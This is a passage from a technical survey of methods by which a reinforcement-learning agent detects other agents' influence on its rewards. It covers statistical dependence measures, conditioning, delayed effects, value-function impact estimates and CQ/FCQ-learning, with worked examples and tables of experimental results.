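| Spearman and Kendall correlations | Consistently rising or falling | Can miss relations that change direction |
| Distance covariance | Any | Needs the distance between every pair of time steps |
| Mutual information, by counting | Any, between discrete values | Maximum depends on the number of values |
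| Mutual information, from neighbouring samples | Any, between continuous values | Unreliable for discrete values |
| Maximal information coefficient | Any | Slow, and can't be updated step by step |

A measure that detects any dependence can flag an agent that has no effect on expected reward. Suppose A always earns 0.5 when B points north, and earns either 0 or 1 with equal probability when B points south. The mutual information is a full bit, because B's direction can be determined from A's reward. But A's expected reward is 0.5 in both cases, so B has no reward influence under the definition based on Q-values, and the Pearson correlation is correctly 0. A high value from one of the more powerful measures shows that the distribution of A's rewards depends on B, but A still has to check whether the average does.

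If the setting and the reward each have only two possible values, the choice of measure matters much less, because any dependence between them is linear and the Pearson correlation can detect any dependence that mutual information can. For larger problems, Rudolph suggests starting with a measure that takes little computation and moving to a more powerful one if it finds nothing. Another option is to run several measures in parallel and combine their results, which could reduce false detections.

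### The box and the saw, worked through

The 0.31 bits given earlier for the box task is calculated from the probabilities in the following table. A and B choose at random, so each of the four combinations of their actions has probability 0.25.

| | A's reward is 1 | A's reward is 0 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B pushes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B pulls | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

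The mutual information compares each entry with the value it would have if B's action and A's reward were independent, which is the product of its row and column totals:

I(r_A; a_B) = 0.25 log₂(0.25 / 0.125) + 0.25 log₂(0.25 / 0.375) + 0.5 log₂(0.5 / 0.375)

= 0.2500 − 0.1462 + 0.2075 ≈ 0.311 bits

The entry with probability 0 contributes nothing. With PUSH coded as 1 and PULL as 0, the Pearson correlation for the same table is about 0.58, so it also detects the influence.

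The mutual information depends on A's behaviour as well as B's. If A pushed only one time in ten, it would fall to about 0.05 bits, because B's action would rarely make a difference. If A always pushed, it would rise to 1 bit. If A always pulled, it would be 0, so A couldn't discover from its log that B can affect its reward.

In the two-man saw example, when choices are random, each of the four combinations of B's action and A's reward has a probability of 0.25. Independence would give the same probabilities, so every term in the sum is 0.25 log₂(0.25 / 0.25) = 0.

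A more powerful measure wouldn't help, because B's action and A's reward are independent as a pair. The true values of distance covariance and the maximal information coefficient would also be 0. Sasankan (2018), in *Mutual Influences in Interwoven Systems and their detection*, describes a task with the same structure, where an agent earns 1 if its setting matches another agent's and 0.5 if it doesn't. The mutual information in that task is also exactly 0.

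The solution is to condition on A's own action. When A pushes, B's pull always earns a reward and B's push never does. Each of these two combinations has a probability of 0.5, and independence would give 0.25, so the mutual information is

0.5 log₂(0.5 / 0.25) + 0.5 log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit

The same holds with the actions reversed when A pulls, so the average is also 1 bit.

The saw in Rudolph's thesis is more complicated. In its left position, it moves only if the left robot pushes and the right robot pulls. In its right position, it moves only if the left robot pulls and the right robot pushes. The unconditioned mutual information between the right robot's action and the left robot's reward is again 0. If the left robot is pushing, the right robot's action matters only when the saw is on the left, which is half the time. This gives the same probabilities as the box task, and so the same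 0.31 bits. Rudolph adds the values for pushing and pulling to get 0.62, whereas the standard conditional mutual information is their average, 0.31.

Conditioning on the saw's position as well would make the influence clearer still. The right robot's action completely determines the left robot's reward in two of the four combinations of saw position and left robot's action, and has no effect in the other two, so the average is 0.5 bits. In general, the test becomes more sensitive if A conditions on whatever determines when B's action matters, which may be part of the environment's state.

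### Conditioning when there are many configurations

A robot with two actions has to divide its log into two parts. A camera with 72 configurations would need 72 parts, and a camera with a continuous pan could need any number of them. Rudolph and colleagues instead split the range of each component in half. For example, A can put the steps in which its own pan was below 180 degrees in one bucket and the rest in another, calculate the measure in each bucket, and add the results.

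The effect of B's pan may depend on B's tilt and zoom as well as on A's own configuration, so A may need to condition on all of them. When A tests one of B's three components, it then conditions on B's other two and all three of its own. Splitting each of these five components in two gives 2⁵ = 32 buckets. A log of 3,000 steps leaves about 94 steps per bucket, which Rudolph found to be enough in the camera network. With far fewer steps per bucket, chance patterns increase the measured dependence.

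A learner can miss an influence if it splits its own settings into only two groups. Suppose A and B each have settings numbered 1 to 4, and A earns a reward if both numbers are odd or both are even. If A puts its settings 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other, each group contains one odd and one even setting. The measured dependence of A's reward on B's setting is then 0 in both groups, as it was without conditioning. *A Mutual Influence-based Learning Algorithm* calls two groups sufficient, but this example shows that they aren't always. Rudolph's later advice in the thesis is safer because it recommends gradually increasing the number of groups if two reveal no influence, while keeping enough samples in each.

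A third agent can hide an influence in the same way. *A Taxonomy for Organic Computing Systems regarding Mutual Influences* (Rudolph and Tomforde, 2016) gives the example of two robot arms that must both hold a workpiece while a third robot drills it. According to the paper, neither arm's influence shows up when the driller looks at that arm separately. But if the arms choose at random whether to hold, each one's influence does show up, because the drilling sometimes succeeds when that arm holds and never succeeds when it lets go, as in the box task.

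A learner can miss another agent's influence when its reward depends on a combination of actions and no single action is generally better. Suppose robot A earns a reward whenever an odd number of robots A, B and C push. If C is as likely to push as to pull, B's pushes and pulls are equally successful, even after A conditions on its own action. B's influence appears only when A also conditions on C's action.

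Rudolph recommends conditioning on the other agent's configuration in such cases, but the number of buckets grows quickly. With three cameras, testing one component means conditioning on the eight others, which creates 256 buckets, so 3,000 steps would provide fewer than 12 per bucket on average. Six cameras would create 131,072 buckets, far more than the number of steps. A therefore can't check every combination of agents this way and needs some prior idea of which ones might act together.

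### How often the measures ranked the right agent first

To test the method, Rudolph and colleagues compared an agent that had real influence with one that had none, and counted a run as correct if the influential agent got the higher value. In the box and saw tasks, the agent without influence was an imaginary robot that also pushed and pulled at random. In the camera network, it was camera C, which stood apart. If neither agent had influence, each would get the higher value about half the time, apart from ties.

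This score shows whether a measure can rank two agents correctly, but not how often A would wrongly conclude that C matters, because A knows in this test that exactly one of the two agents is influential. In practice, A might face five agents that don't affect its rewards, and one of them would still have the highest value.

The box experiment had 100 runs. After 15 steps, most measures ranked B above the notional robot in the vast majority of runs, and by 40 steps all but one did so in every run. The exception was the version of mutual information for continuous values, which took longer to reach that point. Rudolph and colleagues attribute the delay to the task's discrete values. The other measures performed similarly, as one would expect when B has two actions and A has two possible rewards.

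In the saw experiment, which also had 100 runs, the measures ranked B above the notional robot in only 30% to 50% of runs without conditioning. The rate fell below 50% because B and the notional robot often had equal values, and Rudolph and colleagues counted ties as failures. With separate calculations for A's pushes and pulls, the ranking was almost perfect after 30 steps. The continuous version of mutual information again took longer, about 90 steps.

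The camera experiments ran each scenario ten times, with every camera choosing a random pan, tilt and zoom at each step. In the first scenario, all the objects moved through the area between cameras A and B. Most measures ranked B's pan and tilt above C's in every run after a few hundred steps. The two measures designed for continuous data, mutual information from neighbouring samples and the maximal information coefficient, took somewhat longer. Only the maximal information coefficient gave a fairly reliable result for zoom. Rudolph and colleagues explain that B's zoom rarely determines whether A gets a reward and mostly affects how large the reward is.

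In the second scenario, the cameras stood in the same places but objects passed on all sides of A and B. Without conditioning, the measures failed to detect the influence of B's pan within 2,000 steps, and the Pearson correlation also missed B's tilt. With 32 buckets, all of B's components ranked above C's. The results probably differ from the first scenario's because all the objects there were in one place, so some directions were good for B whatever A was doing. With objects on all sides, B's best direction depends more on where A is pointing, as in the saw task. An unconditioned test can therefore miss an influence just because the objects move differently.

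Ten runs are not many, since a method that failed in one run in four would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten. The saw result is stronger evidence for conditioning, because it comes from 100 runs and agrees with a calculation that explains it.

### Effects that arrive later

A can also look for delayed effects by comparing its current reward with B's earlier configurations. For a delay of d steps, each row of the log pairs the reward r_t with the configuration c_{t−d}. A calculates the measure separately for each delay it tests, and a high value at one delay suggests that the effect takes that many steps. If a reliable estimate requires 100 rows, A needs 110 steps to test a delay of ten, because the first ten rewards have no earlier configuration to pair with.

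Rudolph, Hihn and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in *Towards Discovering Delayed Mutual Influences in Organic Computing Systems*. Rudolph's thesis reports a test in a simulated factory with two stations of two workbenches each, where a robot arm carries workpieces from one station to the other. The upper left bench can be idle or perform operation 1 or 2, and the upper right bench can be idle or perform operation 5 or 6. A workpiece needs operation 2 and then operation 5, and a bench gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct operation for its current workpiece. A workpiece takes five steps to travel from the upper left bench to the upper right bench, so the left bench's choice should affect the right bench's reward five steps later.

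The benches chose their settings at random for 700 steps, and Rudolph repeated this 100 times. For each delay from zero to nine steps, the test compared the left bench with a notional bench that had no influence. At a delay of five, the Pearson correlation and the maximal information coefficient ranked the real bench higher in every run. At all other delays, they did so in about half the runs, as expected by chance. Mutual information for continuous values didn't detect the influence even at the correct delay, which again shows that it is a poor choice for discrete settings. Conditioning on the right bench's own setting made little difference, so this task is more like the box than the saw.

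The factory suits the method because the delay is always the same. In the corridor example, if A reaches the parked robot B sometimes after four steps and sometimes after fifteen, the effect is spread over many delays and may be too weak to detect at any of them. The same is true if B's action lowers A's reward slightly over a long period. Testing each delay separately also doesn't measure the total effect. If B's action lowers A's reward by one point after two steps and raises it by one point after six, A could find two influences even though its total undiscounted reward is unchanged.

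Testing past configurations also depends more on agents choosing their configurations at random. If B tends to keep the same configuration for several steps, its configuration five steps ago resembles its current one, so an immediate effect on the learner's reward would also show up at a delay of five steps.

### The cost of testing everyone

With n agents and k components per agent, each agent has to test (n − 1)k components, so the whole network calculates n(n − 1)k values. The six-camera network needs 15 values per camera, or 90 in total. A network of 100 cameras would need 29,700, and considering ten delays would multiply this by ten. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, but the agents can work in parallel, and each agent's share grows only in proportion to their number.

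Rudolph and colleagues ran the six-camera simulation for 150,000 steps on an ordinary desktop processor in about 1.9 hours, including the simulation itself and the cameras' learning. The cameras needed fewer calculations over time because they didn't have to keep testing components they had already added to their states.

Communication can be a bigger problem than computation. Each agent sends (n − 1)k values in every step, or 15 per camera in this network. In a wireless network where devices pass on each other's messages, sending a value to a distant agent takes another transmission for every device along the way. Agents could exchange configurations only with their neighbours, but they would miss any influence from agents further away.

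Rudolph and colleagues suggest reducing the load by having an agent test the others one after another, perhaps starting with the nearest. This makes detection slower. If each test needs 3,000 new steps, testing five other cameras takes 15,000. The agent also can't condition on the configuration of a camera whose messages it isn't currently receiving, so it may miss influences that depend on two cameras together.

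The other way is for A to send its reward to B, which then calculates its own influence on A. Each camera then sends one number instead of three to each of the other five. But if B is to condition on A's configuration, A would have to send that too, which would cancel out the saving. A also has to rely on B to do the calculation and report the result correctly.

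## Can influence be read from a learned value function or model?

To look for B's influence in its reward record, A has to know roughly how long B's actions take to affect its rewards. A doesn't need to know this if it uses a value function, which estimates the total of its future rewards. If A learns a value function that takes the other agents' actions as input, it can change B's action, keep the other inputs the same, and see how much its expected return changes.

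### The highest value minus the lowest

Pieroth and colleagues use this idea to turn their independence condition into a number. For a state s and joint action a, they hold every action except B's fixed and let b run over all the actions B could take. The impact sample is the gap between the best and the worst that B could do for A:

U(s, a) = max_b Q_A(s, a_A, b, a_rest) − min_b Q_A(s, a_A, b, a_rest)

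In the box task, the impact sample is 1 when A pushes and 0 when A pulls. The total impact measurement is the average over all states and joint actions, weighted by how often they occur:

TI = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(s, a) U(s, a)

Here d(s) is the long-run share of time the agents spend in state s, and π(s, a) is the probability that they choose joint action a there. If A pushes half the time, B's total impact on A is 0.5 even if B rarely pushes, because the maximum and minimum cover all of B's possible actions.

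The state impact measurement averages over joint actions in a single state. It can reveal an agent whose total impact is small because it matters a lot at one narrow door and nowhere else. If every agent takes every action with nonzero probability and the agents keep returning to every state, the total impact is zero exactly when A is independent of B.

A can estimate the total impact while it learns. It starts with any number ν and moves it towards the latest impact sample after every step:

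ν ← (1 − α) ν + α U(s, a)

A learns Q_A from its own rewards. It has to observe the state and every agent's actions, but it doesn't need the other agents' rewards or policies.

Pieroth and colleagues prove that ν converges if the learned value function stays bounded and settles down, and if the step sizes α shrink at a suitable rate. Their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. But ν converges to the impact calculated from whatever value function A ends up with, even if that function is wrong. A separate result limits the damage:

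| TI − estimated TI | ≤ 2 × the largest error in Q_A

The factor of 2 is needed because the highest value could be too high by the largest error while the lowest is too low by the same amount. If A knew that all its values were accurate to within 0.1, an estimated impact above 0.2 would prove that B has some influence. In practice A rarely knows its largest error, which may be in a situation it has hardly ever encountered.

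### A random environment and a coin game

Pieroth and colleagues first tested the method in small, randomly generated environments with five agents, five states and two actions per agent. These environments have only 160 combinations of state and joint action, so they could calculate the true impacts and compare them with the estimates. To create independent agents, they stopped actions from affecting the next state and removed the effect of some agents' actions on others' rewards. They varied how many influences remained and ran the experiment with 50 random seeds.

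The estimates improved over time in every case, but the final error was largest where agents had the fewest influences on one another. Pieroth and colleagues explain that a pair of agents is independent only if all the impact samples are zero, and any error in the value function makes the estimates too high. In a separate test where the agents' policies were still changing, the error also fell, though more slowly.

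These results may be better than a learner would get in practice. Pieroth and colleagues tried 1,000 random settings of the learning rates and kept the one whose estimates came closest to the true impacts. A learner in an unfamiliar environment can't choose its settings this way because it doesn't have the true impacts.

The coin game is more realistic. Its three agents earn 1 for any coin they collect. The owner loses 2 when agent 1 takes a coin from agent 2 or 3, or when agent 2 takes one from agent 3, but no other theft carries a penalty. The agents learned independently, and neural networks estimated their values. Over ten seeds, the average estimated impacts had the following pattern:

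| | On agent 1 | On agent 2 | On agent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact of agent 1 | High | High | High |
| Impact of agent 2 | Minimal | High | High |
| Impact of agent 3 | Low | Low | High |

Each agent had a high impact on itself, and the other high values matched the penalties. Pieroth and colleagues also estimated state impacts for two arrangements of the board. Agent 1's impact on agent 2 was high when agent 1 stood next to agent 2's coin, and much lower when it stood next to its own. Agent 2's impact on agent 3 changed in the same way. The state estimates were noisier than the totals, so they compared the arrangements but did not interpret the absolute values.

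In the coin game, the method can separate strong influences from weak ones. Its rate of false detections can't be measured there because no two agents are completely independent. Without exact influence values for comparison, it is also unclear how much of a low estimate is real.

### Why an irrelevant agent gets a positive score

Suppose camera C can point north or south and A's true value is 0.5 either way, so C has no real effect on it. A's estimates contain errors, and might be 0.53 for north and 0.46 for south. The impact is the highest estimate minus the lowest, which is 0.07 here and would still be 0.07 if the two estimates were swapped. Because the impact is never negative, averaging it over more states and actions can't cancel out these errors.

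If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 s. Its average absolute value is √(2/π) times that, or about 1.13s.

For more than two actions, the answer is the expected range of n normal variables, a constant called d₂ that engineers use in quality control. SAS's *D2 Function* gives the formula, in which Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

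d₂(n) = ∫ [ 1 − (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ − Φ(x)ⁿ ] dx

The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists 1.128 for two variables and 2.326 for five. An irrelevant agent in the coin game, which has five moves, would therefore have an expected impact of about 2.33s. For a camera with 12 pan angles, the formula gives 3.26s, so an irrelevant agent seems more influential when it has more actions.

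The bias is much smaller for agents with real influence. Suppose s is 0.1 and B's choice between two actions makes a true difference of 0.5 to A's return. The errors will almost never reverse the order of the two values, so they are as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. The expected estimate is therefore 0.50. With the same errors, the expected estimate for an irrelevant camera with two directions is 0.11. This explains why the final error in the random environments was largest where most agents were independent. A would correctly rank B above C, but would be wrong to conclude that C matters because its estimated impact is above zero.

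More experience reduces the bias only if it makes the value function more accurate. If A averages n rewards for each entry, s shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But Pieroth and colleagues used a fixed learning rate of 0.036 for the value table in the random environments, so each entry keeps moving in response to the latest noise. If the noise is independent across updates and has standard deviation σ, s never falls below about 0.14σ. The expected impact of an irrelevant agent with two actions then stays at about 0.15σ, however long A learns.

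The bias is also larger for an agent that rarely varies its behaviour. Suppose A's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and A has 1,000 observations. If C points north and south equally often, its expected impact is 0.025. If C points north 95% of the time, A has only 50 observations of C pointing south, and the expected impact rises to 0.058.

Errors in a neural network are often not independent. If A overestimates its value by the same amount wherever C points, the error cancels out of the difference. If the errors for C's different actions have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. A network whose output depends little on other agents' actions will therefore have a small bias, but it may also miss real influence.

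Ordinary Q-learning has a similar problem because it uses the maximum of several estimated values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) explains that taking the maximum tends to select overestimated values. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to choose the best action with one value function and evaluate it with another.

A could do something similar by learning two value functions from separate parts of its record. It would use one to choose B's best and worst actions and the other to measure the gap between them. For an irrelevant agent, the expected gap would be zero because the errors in the two functions would be independent. But each function would have less data, and A would underestimate a real influence whenever the first function led it to choose the wrong actions. Pieroth and colleagues didn't test this.

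### The value of interaction

Another approach compares A's expected return with an average over what B might have done. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, by Tonghan Wang and colleagues, defines the value of interaction as the expected difference between A's value given both agents' states and actions, and A's value given only its own, averaged over B's. This is close to the formula for expected returns at the end of the discussion of social influence, except that it averages over B's state as well as its action.

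Wang and colleagues rewrite the part of the difference that concerns the future as

γ [ 1 − p(s′_A | s_A, a_A) / p(s′_A | s, a) ] V_A(s′)

where s and a without a subscript include both agents. In one of their tasks, two agents have to get through a door that stays open only while someone is standing on a switch. Suppose B is on a switch one time in ten when A walks towards the door. A's probability of getting through is 1 if B is known to be there and 0.1 if B's position is unknown. The bracket is then 1 − 0.1/1 = 0.9, so B's contribution is 0.9γ times the value of being on the other side.

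The measure was meant to encourage exploration, so each agent received a bonus for affecting the other's return. To judge detection, Wang and colleagues mapped where in a maze the agents earned this bonus and compared the map with the known positions of switches and doors. They also tried a bonus based on mutual information, which measures how much one agent affects the other's next state, regardless of that state's value.

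With a single door, both bonuses highlighted the right places, the mutual information bonus within 100 training updates and the value of interaction within 2,100. A second maze had six pairs of switches and doors, but only two pairs helped the agents reach the room with the reward. After 7,400 updates, the mutual information bonus still treated all three doors equally, while the value of interaction picked out the two useful pairs. This is good evidence that including value filters out irrelevant effects, although Wang and colleagues didn't count false detections.

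The value of interaction can be zero even when another agent has influence, because positive and negative differences can cancel out. When B tosses a coin in the box task, for example, the differences of +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero. To avoid this, a learner would need to average the absolute differences, which would bring back the upward bias.

Wang and colleagues also tried learning the two value functions separately and subtracting one from the other. Agents trained this way didn't learn to solve the single-door task, but agents whose bonus used estimated transition probabilities did. Estimating these probabilities by counting transitions took 1.6 gigabytes of memory per agent. Estimating them with a neural network took only 0.6 megabytes but made the bonus noisier.

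*PIMAEX* (2025) combines the value of interaction with the social influence reward and adds a third term, which multiplies an agent's influence on another agent's action by the influenced agent's reward. This term can misrepresent how much one agent affects another's reward. If agent B sways agent A's choice between two equally good actions, B scores high whenever A's reward is high, even though B made no difference to that reward.

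### Influence on the next state

A learner can also use a model of the environment without a value function. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure whether a robot arm can affect an object in a given state. Their score compares the object's predicted next position when the arm's action is known with the prediction averaged over all actions:

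C(s) = average over a of D_KL[ p(s′_object | s, a) ‖ p(s′_object | s) ]

Seitzer and colleagues' score is the average social influence score with the other agent's action replaced by the object's next position. They sample 64 actions uniformly at random instead of using the arm's own policy, so the score doesn't fall to zero just because the arm always does the same thing. A neural network predicts the object's next position for each action. The score depends on the state, not on the action taken, so a gripper that is next to the object but moving away still has influence, because another action would have touched the object.

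Seitzer and colleagues tested the score in two simulations where they could label the states in which the agent had influence. In one, an agent slides an object along a line by bumping into it. In the other, a robot arm picks up an object. They labelled a state in the arm simulation as having influence if the object was within the arm's reach for the next step. The table gives two results for each simulation. The ranking score is the probability that a state with influence scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is chance. Average precision is the share of flagged states that have influence, averaged over thresholds.

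| Method | Line: ranking | Line: average precision | Arm: ranking | Arm: average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seitzer and colleagues' score | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Uncertainty about the next position | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Contact with the object | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Attention weights in a neural network | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Seitzer and colleagues' score did best throughout. In the line simulation, the uncertainty method ranked 96% of pairs correctly, but its average precision was only 0.47. Ranking pairs well isn't enough because, when few states have influence, even a low rate of false alarms among the many others can produce more false detections than true ones.

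Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that the agent observes the full state, that the state is already divided into separate objects, and that the model is correct. They also found that neural networks sometimes failed to learn how actions affect objects. *CAIMAN* (2025), which uses the score to train a robot to move objects, combines a simple built-in model of motion with learned corrections. Prediction errors can also raise the score where there is no influence, because a KL divergence, like a maximum minus a minimum, is never negative.

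*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to pairs of agents by measuring the effect of one agent's action on the other's next state. Agent A could use this to detect when B affects its position, but would still need a value function to tell whether the change matters for its rewards.

### Attributing effects without rewards

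Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use only trained agents' policies, without rewards or a value function. They give an agent credit when its action makes its teammates more certain about what to do. Suppose a teammate is equally likely to choose any of four moves before the agent acts, and afterwards chooses one with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.05. The teammate's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to about 0.85 bits, so the agent's credit is about 1.15 bits.

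When several agents act at once, the method applies their actions one at a time in random order and measures the change after each. It averages these changes over many steps and orders. A second score measures whether the action brings the agents' preferred moves closer together.

Selmonaj and colleagues compared these scores with value functions in three games. In a foraging game where agents must surround an apple together, certainty and value tended to rise together. For example, when one agent positioned itself below an apple, its teammates became more certain where to go and their expected returns rose. In a game of tag, however, approaching predators made the prey more certain to flee while lowering its value. In simulated football, the scores matched the value function only loosely.

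Certainty therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether an influence is good or bad. Like the social influence score, the method can also miss B's influence if A's policy doesn't depend on B. It is more useful for understanding a trained team than for helping a learner decide which agents to track.

### Compared with testing the reward record

The main advantage of a value function is that it includes all of B's later effects. An accurate one would include the average reward lost because of the robot parked in the corridor, even when the delay varies, and would offset an early loss against a later gain. A value function also expresses influence in units of reward and can show in which states it occurs.

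Another advantage is that B doesn't have to choose its actions independently of the environment. If a passing car affects both B's direction and A's reward, A can avoid a false link by comparing B's actions in states with the same car. This works only if the state includes the car and B doesn't always act the same way when the car is there.

Including the configurations and actions of all three cameras would make the learning problem much larger, increasing camera A's table from 1,944 entries to 72³ × 27³, or more than seven billion. A would have to learn this table to discover that it didn't need to include C. A neural network can generalize between entries, but its errors are harder to predict. For an effect that arrives after a short, fixed delay, testing the reward record is simpler and needs far less data.

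A value function of this kind also requires A to know what the others did. For agents that can't communicate, *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation* (2026) replaces the missing actions with an estimate of the other agents' combined influence. This may help A choose its own actions, but A can't tell from a combined estimate whether the influence comes from B or C.

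## Can a learner compare its rewards with those it would earn alone?

An agent that has learned a task alone has a rough estimate of what each action earns in each state. If an action starts to earn less in the same state after other agents arrive, they are the likely cause. To make this comparison, camera A only needs a record of its own 1,944 combinations of state and action. A value table covering the combined states and actions of all three cameras would have seven billion entries.

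A solo baseline is a record of the rewards agent A receives, or would expect to receive, when it acts alone. The agent can collect it before the other agents start work, or in a simulation that leaves them out.

In some tasks the baseline is trivial because an agent earns nothing alone. Robot A can never move the heavy box by itself, so a single reward of 1 when other agents are present proves that at least one of them matters. Camera A also needs another agent, because the network requires two viewpoints. The comparison shows that A depends on another agent, but not whether that agent is B or C. A solo baseline is more useful when agents can do their tasks alone and only occasionally get in each other's way, like robots crossing a warehouse.

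### CQ-learning

De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé designed Coordinated Q-learning, or CQ-learning, for tasks of this kind in 2010. An agent ignores the others by default and looks for the few states in which it shouldn't. The method works as follows:

1. A learns alone until its Q-values settle. It keeps its Q-table and the expected immediate reward for each state and action.
2. The agents then share the environment. A still chooses actions from its own state only, and logs its rewards.
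3. For each state and action, A tests whether the logged rewards differ from the stored expectation.
4. If they do, A sorts its rewards in that state by where the other agent was at the time, and repeats the test on each group.
5. If a group differs from the baseline, A adds that combination of its own state and the other agent's state to its table.

The test is Student's t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the amount of noise in the data. For n rewards with average m and standard deviation s, and an expected reward μ, the statistic is

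t = (m − μ) / (s / √n)

The slides *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, give an example in which agent A expects a reward of 20 in a certain state but gets 10, 19, 9, 20 and 20. The average is 15.6, and the t-statistic is −1.76. If the expected reward were still 20, an average at least this low would occur about 8% of the time, so these five rewards aren't enough to flag the state at the usual 5% threshold.

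In the same example, sorting A's rewards by B's position makes the pattern much clearer, because most of the apparent noise came from B's movements. A gets 20, 19 and 20 when B is in one position, 20 every time when B is in another, and 10, 9 and 10 when B is in a third. For the third position, t is −31 and the p-value is about 0.0005, even with only three rewards.

A adds to its table only the combination of positions that caused the trouble. Suppose two robots each have nine possible positions. A finds that three of B's positions matter when A is in cell 4, and two matter when A is in cell 6. A's table then covers 14 states, its own nine positions plus these five combinations, compared with 81 for all combinations. When A enters cell 4, it checks where B is. If B is in one of the recorded positions, A uses the values for that combination. Otherwise it uses its ordinary values for cell 4.

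Each combination has a confidence value, which rises when A enters the cell and finds B in the recorded position, and falls when B is somewhere else. If the value drops too low, A deletes the combination and goes back to ignoring B in that cell.

This rule removes rare combinations, whether or not they are correct. Suppose each match adds 2 to the confidence and each mismatch subtracts 1. A combination then tends to remain only if B is in the recorded position on more than a third of A's visits. A would eventually forget a rare but heavily penalized collision, and it could keep a false detection indefinitely if B spends most of its time in the recorded position.

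### Using early experience as the baseline

De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé later removed the need for a solo phase in *Adaptive State Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that agents at first explore almost at random and rarely meet, so their early rewards should resemble those they would earn alone.

For each state and action, A permanently stores its first 60 rewards and keeps a second list of the latest 60. At every step, a t-test checks whether the recent average is significantly lower than the early one. If so, another t-test checks whether the reward A has just received is low even compared with the recent rewards. If it is, A looks at where the other agents are and records the combination.

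A learner's early rewards are a good substitute for those it would earn alone only if other agents rarely affected them. In the box task, B's random pushes already determine half of A's early rewards for pushing. If B keeps choosing at random, A's rewards never change, so the test misses B's large influence because it detects only changes in influence.

The test also detects only drops in reward. If B learns to push every time, A's average reward for pushing rises from 0.5 to 1, and the test does not flag the change. This makes sense for avoiding collisions, but also detecting which agents help the learner would require a two-sided test.

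### Results in gridworlds

De Hauwere and colleagues tested these methods in gridworlds, which are maps made of square cells. Agents had to reach a goal. If they collided, they received a penalty and stayed where they were. The slides give the following averages for two maps with two agents. A joint-state learner always includes both agents' positions in its state.

| Method | Small map: states | Collisions | Steps | Larger map: states | Collisions | Steps |
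| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent learners | 9 | 2.7 | 22.2 | 43 | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| Joint-state learners | 81 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1,849 | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| CQ-learning, solo phase | 10 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 49.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| CQ-learning, no solo phase | 10.9 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 49.9 | 0.1 | 6.0 |

On the small map, both agents' best first moves lead to the same cell. CQ-learning with a solo phase added one state and avoided the collision. On the larger map, it added about six states and did slightly better than agents that always tracked each other. Without the solo phase, it performed almost as well, though the number of states varied more between runs.

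De Hauwere and colleagues describe some spurious states but don't report a rate of false detections. In a map where three agents had to pass through a tunnel, agents sometimes left their usual route to explore, collided in an unusual place and recorded the combination. Most of these states soon disappeared because the same combination rarely came up again. The combinations that lasted were mostly around the tunnel entrance, where collisions were most likely.

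These results are good evidence that CQ-learning finds real conflicts, but they hardly test whether it avoids false detections. Apart from collisions, moves and rewards were deterministic in these experiments. An agent that met no others during an episode would get exactly the rewards it expected, so random variation could almost never cause a false detection. CQ-learning's test could do much worse for Camera A, whose rewards depend on how many objects happen to pass.

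### Conflicts that show up late

CQ-learning flags the state in which the reward drops, which may be too late. If two robots enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends, they are penalized when they meet in the middle, but one of them should have waited outside. *Solving Delayed Coordination Problems in MAS* (De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé, 2011) addressed this with Future Coordinating Q-learning (FCQ-learning), which tests the total reward from a state to the end of the episode, so it can flag states that come before a conflict.

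If A has first trained alone, FCQ-learning starts from its solo Q-values and keeps updating them when other agents are present. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, checks whether the values in a state now differ from the solo ones. If they do, A begins recording its total reward from that state onwards, grouped by B's position. A Friedman test, which uses the rewards' ranks, then checks whether the totals differ between positions. If they do, A adds that combination of state and position to its table.

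Both tests are necessary. The fuller account in the *Proceedings of the Adaptive and Learning Agents Workshop 2011* demonstrates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by training an agent alone and then reducing the reward at its goal. The test detected a change first in the cell next to the goal, then in successively earlier cells back to the starting point, although no other agent had caused the change. A departure from the solo values therefore shows only that something is different, and A needs the Friedman test to connect the difference to B.

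If A has no solo values, it skips the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and records totals in every state. This produces much more data to test, most of it irrelevant.

The corridor map has 43 cells, and the highest possible reward is 20. Independent learners never found a way through, because the penalties for entering the corridor kept them out. The other methods had the following results:

| Method | States | Collisions | Steps | Reward |
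| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint-state learners | 1,849 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 13.1 |
| Learning of Coordination | 54 | 1.7 | 167.2 | −157.5 |
| FCQ-learning, solo phase | 124.5 | 0.1 | 17.3 | 16.6 |
| FCQ-learning, no solo phase | 135.0 | 0.2 | 19.2 | 15.4 |

In Melo and Veloso's Learning of Coordination method, agents learn when to take a special action that checks where the others are. The method relies on immediate rewards, so its agents learned to check only after they had entered the corridor.

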